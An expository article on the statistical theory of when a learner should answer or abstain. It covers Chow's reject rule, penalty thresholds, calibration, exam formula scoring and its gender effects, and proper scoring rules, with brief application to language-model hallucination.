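# When a learner should guess and when it should abstain: the statistical theory

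## The choice between answering and abstaining

Selective prediction is the branch of statistical learning theory concerned with learners that can abstain from answering. Most machine-learning systems return an answer for every input, even when the evidence for it is poor. Research on selective prediction studies when a learner should abstain and how much data it needs to distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones.

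A machine is reading the amount on a bank check, but a smudge covers part of one digit, and what remains fits a 4 about as well as a 9. The machine can choose a digit and risk putting a wrong amount into somebody's account, or it can pass the check to a clerk, which takes a minute of the clerk's time. The theory began when C. K. Chow, then an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, analyzed almost exactly this machine in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). He returned to it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), and Ashok Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

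Chow was considering documents printed with numerals and a few symbols in magnetic ink. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, which rarely matched any ideal character exactly because worn printing and noise in the device distorted it. Chow treated reading the signal as a problem in decision theory, in which one assigns a loss to every possible outcome and chooses the rule with the lowest expected loss. The losses can differ. Reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9, presumably because an asterisk in the middle of an amount is an obvious error. In the 1970 paper, doubtful characters go to a second scan or to manual inspection. The paper notes that these include some characters the machine would have read correctly.

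El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count these two papers among the earliest on the subject, and *Learning with Rejection* credits Chow with the first study of how errors trade off against refusals. Chow called abstention "rejection," and many papers still use the term "reject option." The choice also arises outside check reading. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, starts with a general practitioner who can either diagnose an odd set of symptoms or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money but avoids acting on a mistake.

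### The set-up

The input, x, is what the learner sees, which here is the signal from one character. The label, y, is the right answer, which here is the character actually on the check. Pairs of inputs and labels come from a probability distribution P. Anyone who knew P could work out the posterior probability of each label, meaning its probability given the input. For the smudge, these might be 0.55 for a 4, 0.42 for a 9 and 0.03 for everything else together. The best guess is then a 4, and it is wrong for 45% of smudges that look like this one.

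A learner does not know P. It has a random sample of m labeled examples drawn independently from P, and the usual assumption is that later inputs come from the same P. This is a strong assumption, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate with a coin in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A run of tosses is enough to estimate the coin's bias and put a confidence interval around the estimate, but if somebody may swap the coin between tosses, the earlier tosses no longer help predict the next one. The learner uses the sample to pick a rule from a hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules that its designer fixed in advance.

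To this standard picture El-Yaniv and Wiener add one more function. Their selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f assigns a label to every input and g gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that the learner answers at all. Usually g is simply 0 or 1; values in between allow for a coin toss in borderline cases. Two quantities then describe how the pair performs:

- coverage: Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]
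- selective risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

Here E is the average over P, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of inputs that the learner answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose the machine sees 100 digits, answers 60 and gets 6 of them wrong. Its coverage is 60%. Its selective risk is 6 out of 60, or 10%. Its overall error rate is 6 out of 100, or 6%, which is what Chow means by "error rate," so anyone comparing older and newer papers has to check the denominator. A second machine that answers 90 of the 100 digits and gets 9 wrong has a higher overall error rate, 9%, even though its selective risk is also 10% and its answers are just as likely to be right.

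If the first machine had to answer the other 40 digits too, and got 24 of them right, its correct answers would rise from 54 to 78 and its errors from 6 to 22. Abstaining therefore prevents 16 errors but loses 24 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is compared with using a minute of the clerk's time. Chow's rule (answer only if the top posterior probability is high enough) makes this comparison exact. Neither coverage nor selective risk is very informative alone. A machine that abstains on everything never errs, but its selective risk is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Researchers therefore plot selective risk against coverage, as a risk-coverage curve.

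*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to build the function g into a system: a filter in front of the predictor, a check on the predictor's output and confidence, and a single model that has "I don't know" as one of its possible outputs. The filter is the easiest to add to an existing system, but it measures only how closely an input resembles the training data. It catches a character from an alphabet missing from that data, but not a smudge halfway between a 4 and a 9 if such smudges are common there.

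### Two reasons for doubt

Hüllermeier and Waegeman call doubt from randomness aleatoric and doubt from ignorance epistemic. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and also on whether the word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". They point out that a dictionary settles the meaning of the word (it means "head"), but nothing available settles how the coin will land. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the two terms to two old notions of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief.

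The check reader can be uncertain because the labels are noisy or because it has too little data. If 55% of all smudges of a certain shape are 4s and 42% are 9s, the label is noisy even for someone who knows the true distribution P, and a million more examples of that shape would only confirm the percentages. If a bank adopts a new typeface and the machine has only two samples of it, the doubt comes from too little data, and a larger sample would probably resolve it.

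A single probability does not show whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or from chance. Let α be the probability that a coin lands heads. Someone who knows nothing about α might spread belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1, and would then predict heads with the average probability, ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2. Someone certain that the coin is fair also predicts 1/2. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this calculation to show that averaging over hypotheses, the standard Bayesian way to predict, removes the distinction.

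The source of a learner's doubt does not matter for one isolated decision with fixed scores, because the expected score depends only on the averaged probability. Bayesians often argue that this holds whenever the learner can only answer or abstain. But after abstaining, the learner may be able to wait or to request the label of a well-chosen example, which helps only when the doubt comes from missing data. A learner may also have no defensible starting beliefs to average over, and so no single probability to use. Much of the theory of learning from samples addresses that situation.

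Whether doubt counts as noise or as something the learner can reduce depends on how the problem is described. Two classes that overlap when the learner measures one feature may separate cleanly once it measures a second. Doubt that was noise then becomes reducible, but the fitting problem is harder and needs more data. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* accordingly makes reducibility depend on what one counts as knowledge. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares physicists' usage with that of machine-learning researchers, finds that the two groups disagree even about the word "model" and about what is uncertain. The practical remedy is to fix the inputs, the labels, the hypothesis class and P first, and then to define noise as the doubt that remains for someone who knows P.

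Some doubt remains however much data the learner has, even when the labels contain no noise. If the true boundary between two classes is curved and the hypothesis class contains only straight lines, the learner will keep making mistakes near the bends. Hendrickx and colleagues group this case with noisy labels under "ambiguity" and reserve "novelty" for inputs unlike anything in the training set, so their two categories do not correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Learning theory handles the mismatch between the hypotheses and the true boundary separately, with an assumption about the hypothesis class.

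### Realizable and agnostic learning

A problem is realizable if some rule in the hypothesis class labels everything correctly. The agnostic case doesn't assume that such a rule exists, because the labels may be noisy or the class may lack the right rule. The learner instead has to achieve an error rate close to that of the best rule in the class, however high that is. For example, if random noise flips 10% of the labels, a 12% error rate is good.

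The simplest example is the class of thresholds on a line. Each rule has a cut-off θ and labels a number x positive if x ≥ θ and negative otherwise. Suppose the sample has negatives at 0.2 and 0.35 and positives at 0.6 and 0.9. In the realizable case, the true cut-off must be above 0.35 and at most 0.6. Every rule that fits the sample labels inputs up to 0.35 negative and inputs from 0.6 upward positive, so the learner can be certain there. Between 0.35 and 0.6 these rules disagree, and all of that doubt comes from lack of data. If the sample also had a positive at 0.3, no threshold would fit it, and eliminating the rules that don't fit would leave the learner with none.

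The doubt a sample leaves also depends on how rich the class of candidate rules is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a sample in the plane and three new points to classify. If the candidate rules are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, the sample determines the labels of two of the three points. The same sample determines none of them if the class also includes tilted rectangles.

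### VC dimension

The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, for some placement of the points. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single point positive or negative, but no threshold can label the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Intervals, which label everything between two end points positive and everything else negative, have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

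There are infinitely many thresholds, so a more useful measure of a class is the number of different labelings its rules can produce on a given sample. Ten points on a line have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labelings, of which thresholds can produce 11 and intervals 56. A class that can produce all 1,024 will fit the sample whatever the truth is, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the next point. Thresholds can produce so few labelings that a perfect fit is much less likely to be a coincidence. A higher VC dimension generally means that the learner needs more examples before a good fit is worth trusting.

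### Calibration

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and the obvious way to abstain is to withhold answers with low scores. To work as probabilities, the scores must be calibrated, which means they match frequencies. If the machine names 1,000 digits with 70% confidence each, it should get about 700 right. True posterior probabilities are always calibrated, but other scores can be calibrated too. If half of all digits were 4s and half 9s, a machine that reported 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help choose which checks to send to the clerk.

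Calibration is also a property of averages, whereas a patient, in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case. They show two photographs that an image-recognition network misclassifies, answering "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% confidence and "stone wall" with 87.63%. Two such errors are little evidence of poor calibration, which can only be detected over many answers, since even a calibrated network should get about 17 in every 100 of its 83% answers wrong. Poor calibration does seem to be common. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, call thresholds on confidence natural and straightforward but warn that they may fail when the predictor is not calibrated, and that it often is not.

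### Three questions

Chow asked what a learner should do if it knows the posterior probabilities. This problem involves no learning, because the learner can calculate the best choice for every input from those probabilities and the loss assigned to each outcome.

What a learner can achieve with only a sample and a hypothesis class depends heavily on whether the problem is realizable and on where the inputs come from. The easier case is when inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Balsubramani also surveys a harder case, in which an adversary picks each input after seeing everything the learner has done so far.

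Mao and colleagues give question answering and text generation as reasons to study abstention, because a language model cannot always produce a factual answer and may instead produce a hallucination, a false or misleading statement. But while a digit reader chooses among ten labels, a language model chooses among an enormous number of possible strings, many of which may be correct and most of which are not. Much of its training data is also plain text rather than questions paired with marked answers, so it is not obvious what should serve as the label.

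## How the penalty for a wrong answer sets the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. The learner has an answer in mind that is correct with probability p. If it gives the answer, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when (1 + λ)p ≥ λ, which is the same as

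p ≥ t, where t = λ/(1 + λ)

If there are several possible answers, the learner needs to consider only the most probable one, because the expected score rises with p and every wrong answer carries the same penalty. This leads to Chow's rule, under which the learner gives the most probable answer if its probability is at least t and otherwise abstains. When p equals t, answering and abstaining have the same expected score, so the learner can do either.

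For the smudged digit, the best guess was a 4, with probability 0.55. If λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the machine should answer, for an expected score of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If λ = 3, the threshold is 0.75 and the same answer, with the same evidence, has an expected score of 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, so the check should go to the clerk.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also calculate the expected loss from a wrong decision. The expected score of an answer equals (1 + λ)(p − t), so a learner that answers when it should abstain, or abstains when it should answer, loses (1 + λ)·|p − t| on average. This loss is small when p is close to the threshold t. At the same distance from the threshold, it is five times as large at λ = 9 as at λ = 1.

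### Three scales for the same decision

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the penalty as L and point out that a test can replace it with a reward for abstaining. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. An answer earns p on average, so the learner compares p with t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t restores the penalty scale, on which a correct answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), which is −λ. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version for instructions because they find its incentive easier to understand.

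Chow's scale uses losses, obtained by subtracting each score on the reward scale from 1. The loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c = 1 − t for an abstention. An answer has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the learner should answer if 1 − p is no more than c.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t, also the reward for abstaining | Abstention cost c | Expected score, on the penalty scale, of an answer that is 60% likely to be right | Better choice |
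|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.0 | abstain |

Adding the same number to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which choice is better. If a correct answer earns A, an abstention B and a wrong answer W, with A the highest and W the lowest, the threshold is (B − W)/(A − W). One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, which makes the threshold 1.4/2 = 0.7. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses scores of 1 − t, 0 and −t, so the expected score for answering is p − t.

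The conversions are easy to get wrong. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a 2025 preprint gave a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, where the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 2/3. Someone who is 70% sure should answer if the penalty is 2, because the expected score is 0.1, but should abstain if told to answer only when more than 75% sure.

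### When abstaining cannot help

With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this for a test-taker with any beliefs about the correct answer, as long as the grader gives only 1 or 0 and every abstention gets 0. They assume the list of plausible answers is finite and at least one of them is right. At least one answer must then have a positive probability of being right, and giving it earns more than 0 on average. If a question had no right answer, a guess would earn 0, the same as an abstention.

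A small penalty may also give the learner no reason to abstain. If exactly one of k labels is right, their probabilities add up to 1, so the most probable label always has a probability of at least 1/k. Abstaining can therefore beat answering only if t is greater than 1/k, which means the penalty λ must exceed 1/(k − 1). The penalty must be above 1/9 for ten digits and above 1/3 for four options. At a penalty of 1/3, a blind guess on a four-option exam question has an expected score of zero.

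With two labels, t has to be above 1/2 and λ above 1. *Learning with Rejection* explains that a coin toss between two labels has an average loss of 1/2, so a learner has no reason to abstain when Chow's cost c is 1/2 or more. When c = 0, abstaining carries no penalty and the learner can always abstain. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state Chow's rule for two classes with a threshold of at least 1/2. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, proves that the same limit applies to a learner that has only a random sample, when the problem is realizable and the measure is the worst-case expected score.

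A threshold above 1/k makes abstaining potentially useful, but doesn't guarantee that it will be. If the machine's best guess always has a probability of at least 0.95, the machine will never send a check to the clerk at a threshold of 0.9. For a free-text question, k is enormous and 1/k is practically zero, so the best guess can be very unlikely to be right, and even a small penalty can make abstaining worthwhile.

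With two labels, positive and negative, Chow's rule tells the learner to answer "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 1 − c, answer "negative" if it is below c, and abstain in between. In principle, the learner can follow this rule without a precise estimate of the probability, as long as it knows which side of each cut-off the probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with c = 0.2, where the learner answers "positive" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

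### When some errors cost more than others

The version of Chow's rule above treats all errors alike. For the doctor deciding whether to diagnose or refer, missing a serious illness is probably much worse than a false alarm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general version. For each possible answer, the learner averages the loss over the possible true labels, weighting each label by its posterior probability. It gives the answer with the lowest average loss if that loss is below the loss for abstaining. When every error has a loss of 1, the lowest average loss is 1 minus the highest posterior probability, so the general rule reduces to the simpler one.

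Suppose a missed illness has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.5, and the patient is ill with probability 0.2. Sending the patient home has an expected loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2. Diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so it is the better diagnosis even though the patient is probably healthy. Referral is better still, with a loss of 0.5. When errors have unequal losses, the best answer need not be the most probable one, so comparing only the highest posterior probability with a threshold can lead to the wrong decision.

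Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the cut-offs for two labels. Let a be the cost of missing the illness, b the cost of a false alarm and r the cost of a referral. The doctor should send the patient home if the probability of illness is below r/a, diagnose the illness if it is above 1 − r/b, and refer in between. With the numbers above, the doctor refers patients whose probability of illness lies between 0.05 and 0.5. There is room between the cut-offs only if

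r < ab/(a + b)

If both errors carry a penalty of 1, the limit is the familiar 1/2. Here it is 10/11, or about 0.91, so a referral can be worthwhile even when its penalty is nearly as large as the penalty for a false alarm.

Hu also allows the cost of abstaining to depend on the true label. If the delay raises the cost of referring an ill patient to 2, while referring a healthy one still costs 0.5, the range of probabilities at which the doctor should refer shrinks to between about 0.06 and 0.2. There are now six costs, one for each combination of two true labels and three decisions, but they affect the decisions only through the two cut-offs. Many sets of costs give the same cut-offs, so an observer cannot work out the costs from the doctor's decisions.

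### Following a wrong probability

All of this assumes p is right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact posterior probabilities, which nobody has in practice. A penalty gives the learner a reason to abstain when its chances are poor, but doesn't help it find out what they are, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also notes.

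Suppose a learner believes each of its answers has an 80% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are. The threshold is 0.75, so λ = 3. Because 0.8 is above the threshold, the learner answers, expecting 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points per question, or 20 points over 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and scores 60 − 120 = −60. It would have scored 0 by abstaining throughout. The formula for a wrong decision gives the same loss per question, 4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

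This overconfidence leads the learner to the wrong choice only when the threshold lies between its true success rate and its stated confidence, here between 0.6 and 0.8. At t = 0.5 the learner is right to answer, although it scores 0.2 per question on average instead of the 0.6 it expected. At t = 0.9 it correctly abstains.

Underconfidence loses points too. A learner that puts its chance of being right at 0.6, but is right 80% of the time, will abstain at t = 0.75 and give up an average of 0.2 points per question. Wrongly abstaining loses at most the 1 point that a correct answer would have earned, whereas wrongly answering can lose up to λ points. At a penalty of 9, the worst-case loss from overconfidence is therefore nine times as large as that from underconfidence.

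Wang and colleagues tested ten language models from 2025 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a hard test of expert academic knowledge, using 128 questions at each penalty. The models stated how confident they were, and the researchers applied the threshold rule to those stated confidences. For penalties of 10 and above, this gave all ten models a better average score than their own choices about when to abstain. The averages were still negative, ranging from −0.004 for GPT-5-nano to −0.462 for Gemini 2.5 Flash after division by 1 + λ, while never answering would have earned 0. A penalty of 10 puts the threshold at about 0.91, so the wrong answers that made the averages negative all had a stated confidence of at least about 91%.

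A calibrated learner can avoid this kind of loss even if it doesn't know the true posterior probabilities. At λ = 3, its 80% answers earn 0.2 points each on average, and its answers at every other confidence level above the threshold also gain points on average. A calibrated learner that follows the rule therefore does at least as well, on average, as one that always abstains. It may still do worse than a learner with more informative confidence scores.

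### What the learner wants and what abstaining costs

The derivation also assumes that the learner wants to maximize its expected score. This is convenient because expected scores add up, so the learner can decide each question separately, even if its errors tend to occur together. But the expected score doesn't account for risk. If a learner answers ten independent questions with p = 0.8 and λ = 3, its expected total is 2 points, but it has about a 32% chance of getting three or more wrong, which makes the total negative. Someone who would lose their job over a negative total might reasonably abstain on all ten, while someone who needs 10 points to pass has to answer every question, however low p is.

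An organization may also care more about a rate than a score. In 1957, Chow proposed minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate as an alternative to minimizing expected loss. Franc and colleagues note that a target of this kind can be preferable because the losses from errors and abstentions may be measured in different units. A bank can count misread checks and minutes of a clerk's time without knowing how many minutes one misread check is worth, which it would have to know to apply Chow's rule.

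The right penalty for a wrong answer is especially unclear for language models. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator. They also note that OpenAI's published specification for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer best and a wrong answer worst. This ranking is consistent with every threshold t strictly between 0 and 1, so two developers could both accept it and still disagree about whether a model that is 60% sure should answer.

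Even for the check reader, the cost of abstaining, c, depends on how accurately the clerk reads the digits passed on. If the clerk's minute costs 2% as much as a misread check and the clerk never makes a mistake, c is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.98. A clerk who misreads 10% of the smudged digits raises c to 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, which lowers the threshold to 0.88. The error rate that matters is the clerk's rate on the digits that the machine declines, which are likely to be harder than average for the clerk too.

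## Exam penalties, scoring rules and suspended belief

Many multiple-choice exams give 1 point for a correct answer and deduct something for a wrong one, but not for a blank. The classic deduction, known as formula scoring, is 1/(k − 1) of a point on a question with k options. A blind guess then earns nothing on average, because one right guess offsets k − 1 wrong ones. A wrong answer loses a full point on a true-false question, a third of a point with four options and a quarter of a point with five. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* describes these deductions in a Dutch medical test of 200 questions, which roughly 10,000 students took four times a year. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, traces back to 1951 an alternative in which a blank earns 1/k of a point and a wrong answer loses nothing. Both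 methods set the threshold t at 1/k, so they give candidates the same incentive to answer.

A candidate who can rule out one option should guess among the others. If j of the k options remain and look equally likely, the expected score of a guess is

1/j − (1 − 1/j)/(k − 1) = (k − j)/(j(k − 1))

With four options, the expected gain from guessing is 1/9 of a point after ruling out one and 1/3 after ruling out two. Even a slight preference for one option makes the gain positive, because it raises that option's probability above 1/k. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) therefore conclude in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that a rational candidate who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a question blank. Yet the instructions for exams with formula scoring tend to discourage guessing, which is poor advice for such a candidate.

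### How candidates respond

Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave participants practice questions from the SAT II history tests, American college admission tests, and varied whether a wrong answer carried a penalty. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer questions than men when there was one, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

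Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam, where the stakes were much higher. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that the gap between women and men in skipped questions shrank after the change. The gaps in scores narrowed too, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, used about 10,000 mathematics tests in which a blank earned a reward on half of the questions and scored the same as a wrong answer on the other half. Girls left more blanks than boys when blanks earned a reward.

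It is less clear how much this matters for final scores. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* (2016), Perrone and Funk randomized which questions carried a penalty in a microeconomics exam for more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women did better than men on questions with and without penalties, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Risk aversion changed how students answered but not their overall scores. In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna use data from the Turkish university entrance exam to estimate that women and high-ability students are more averse to risk, but that this has only a small effect on scores.

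The disagreement may arise partly because the harm from leaving blanks depends on which questions people skip. With four options and a deduction of 1/3, a candidate who leaves ten blanks loses about 1.1 points on average if they could have ruled out one option on each question, and about 4.7 if they were 60% sure of each answer. *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* looked at 15 exams with large gender gaps, in which women abstained 3% more often than men and had 3% fewer correct answers, with no significant difference in wrong answers. The extra answers that men gave therefore seem to have been mostly right. Because the comparison covers only exams with large gaps, it probably overstates the typical loss.

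The wording of the rule may also matter. In *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, Bereby-Meyer and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants read about hypothetical tests and stated how certain they would need to be before answering. The required certainty shifted with the framing of the scoring rule, though it should not for someone maximizing the expected score.

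### Pass marks

Some blanks and guesses look like mistakes but are sensible because the candidate has a goal other than maximizing her expected score. Suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point, so t = 0.5, and a candidate needs one more point to pass. Three questions remain, and her best answer to each has an independent 40% chance of being right. If she leaves them all blank, she fails. If she answers one, she passes with probability 0.4, even though that answer loses 0.2 points on average. If she answers all three, she needs at least two right, and the probability of that is about 0.35. Her best plan is to answer exactly one question, even though her chance of getting it right is below t.

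If she already had exactly the pass mark, she should leave everything blank, because even an answer with a 90% chance of being right would add a 10% chance of failing. So depending on how many points she has, the same candidate may be right to guess when her confidence is below the threshold, or to abstain when it is above. She also can't decide on each question separately, because the value of answering one depends on what she does with the rest.

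Budescu and Bar-Hillel argue that such differences in goals, along with people's limited ability to judge their own uncertainty, make it very hard to write good instructions for formula scoring. They prefer number-right scoring, which has no penalty, so almost anyone does best by answering every question. However, lucky guesses then add noise to the scores. Akyol and colleagues find that penalties make scores considerably more accurate, and they favor keeping them. The choice depends on whether the examiner worries more about luck or about differences in test-takers' willingness to take risks.

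Examiners can avoid part of this dilemma by asking for more than a single answer. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes exams in which students assign a probability to every option. Harrison, Ross and Swarthout let people spread their answers according to how sure they were, with money at stake. Women scored higher than men in this format, according to PsyPost's *Updating the multiple choice test reveals a hidden cognitive advantage in women*.

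### Averaging over every penalty

A way to score a reported probability is to ask how well it would serve at every possible threshold. Let q be the learner's reported confidence in its answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At threshold t, the learner answers if q is at least t and scores y − t. Otherwise it abstains and scores 0. This is the score on the penalty scale divided by 1 + λ, so it leads to the same decisions. If every t between 0 and 1 gets equal weight, the average score is

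∫₀^q (y − t) dt = yq − q²/2

The integral stops at q because the learner abstains at all higher thresholds. Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and completing the square gives

yq − q²/2 = y/2 − (y − q)²/2

The squared error (y − q)² is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. The term y/2 depends only on the outcome, which a forecaster cannot affect, so maximizing the average score over all thresholds is the same as minimizing the Brier score.

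If the answer is right with probability p and the learner reports q, the expected average score is pq − q²/2, which is highest at q = p. Any other report lowers it by (p − q)²/2. The overconfident learner that claims 80% but is right 60% of the time loses 0.02 per question, all of it at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper.

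The term y/2 matters if the learner chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Under the Brier score alone, the learner could give an absurd answer with zero confidence and score perfectly. Under yq − q²/2, the same response would earn 0. An honest learner earns p²/2 on average, so it does best to give its most probable answer.

### What one penalty misses

Thresholds need not all have equal weight. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a way of comparing forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and every simple two-decision problem as special cases. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the connection between scoring rules and decisions with the example of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one loses 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home loses 4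 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. The umbrella is worth carrying if the probability of rain is above 2/5, so a forecast affects the outcome only through which side of 2/5 it falls on.

Now suppose that the forecaster doesn't know which decision will come up. Let w(t) be the weight on threshold t, which combines how likely a decision with that threshold is and how much depends on it. Applied to a learner's answer, the expected losses from a report q are

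- if the answer is right: ∫_q^1 (1 − t) w(t) dt
- if the answer is wrong: ∫₀^q t w(t) dt

The learner incurs a loss at thresholds above q if its answer is right, because it abstained there and should have answered, and at thresholds below q if its answer is wrong, because it answered there and should have abstained. Any such weighting gives a proper scoring rule, which is strictly proper if w(t) is positive almost everywhere. Apart from some degenerate cases, every proper rule comes from such a weighting. Constant weight gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor. The weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is large near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score, under which the loss is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

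A test with one fixed penalty puts all the weight on one threshold. The resulting scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper, because every report on the same side of the threshold leads to the same choice. At t = 0.75, a learner gains nothing by distinguishing 76% confidence from 99%, or 10% from 74%.

Two calibrated learners each answer 80% of questions correctly. Learner A reports 80% confidence on every question, while Learner B reports 99% on half of the questions and 61% on the other half.

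| Threshold t | Penalty λ | A's average score (y − t if it answers) | B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0.045 |
| All, equally weighted | – | 0.320 | 0.338 |

At a penalty of 1 both learners answer everything, so the test cannot show that B knows much more about which of its answers to trust. The average over all thresholds shows only a small difference, because the learners behave alike at many of them.

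The right weights depend on what the probabilities are for. Levinstein points out that a 1% chance of one's house burning down calls for a very different insurance decision than a 0.01% chance, so small probabilities deserve a lot of weight there. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the probability is above or below roughly one half. Equal weights on t also reflect a choice, because t = λ/(1 + λ) and so all the penalties above 9 together get only a tenth of the weight. Dividing by 1 + λ shrinks the scores at those penalties further. Without that division, a right answer would earn q on average and a wrong one q + ln(1 − q), which falls without limit as q approaches 1. This rule is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does.

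### Belief as a bet

Philosophers have used the same calculation to ask when to believe a proposition and when to suspend judgment. William James wrote in 1897 that would-be knowers have two commandments, to seek truth and to avoid error. Believing everything would satisfy the first and believing nothing would satisfy the second, so a thinker has to weigh them against each other.

Isaac Levi did this in *Gambling with Truth* (1967) by treating the choice of what to believe as a decision problem. A question has n possible answers, and the inquirer rejects some of them and believes that the truth is among the rest. In the simplest version, keeping j answers has an expected value of

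P(the truth is among the answers kept) − b·j/n

where b, between 0 and 1, measures how boldly the inquirer wants to narrow things down. Keeping an answer adds its probability to the first term and costs b/n, so the inquirer rejects every answer with a probability below b/n. For a yes-or-no question, this means believing "yes" if its probability is above 1 − b/2. With b = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75.

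Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, scores each proposition separately. A true belief gains R, a false belief loses W, and having no belief scores 0. On average, then, believing a proposition with probability p is worthwhile if

p > W/(R + W)

With R = 1 and W = λ, this is the threshold t. Easwaran assumes that W is at least as large as R. If W were smaller, someone could be sure of a gain by believing both that a coin will land heads and that it will not.

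Dorst (2019), in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, reaches the same formula and uses it to defend the Lockean thesis, which holds that one should believe a proposition exactly when one is confident enough of it. He also lets the reward for a true belief and the penalty for a false one vary with the question. Suppose Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. If the penalty is twice the reward, the threshold is 2/3, and one should suspend judgment on whether Steve will win. But somebody who asks "Who do you think will win?" wants a name, and on Dorst's account this question lowers the penalty for naming the wrong person. If the penalty falls to 0.923 times the reward, the threshold is just below 0.48, and one should believe that Steve will win.

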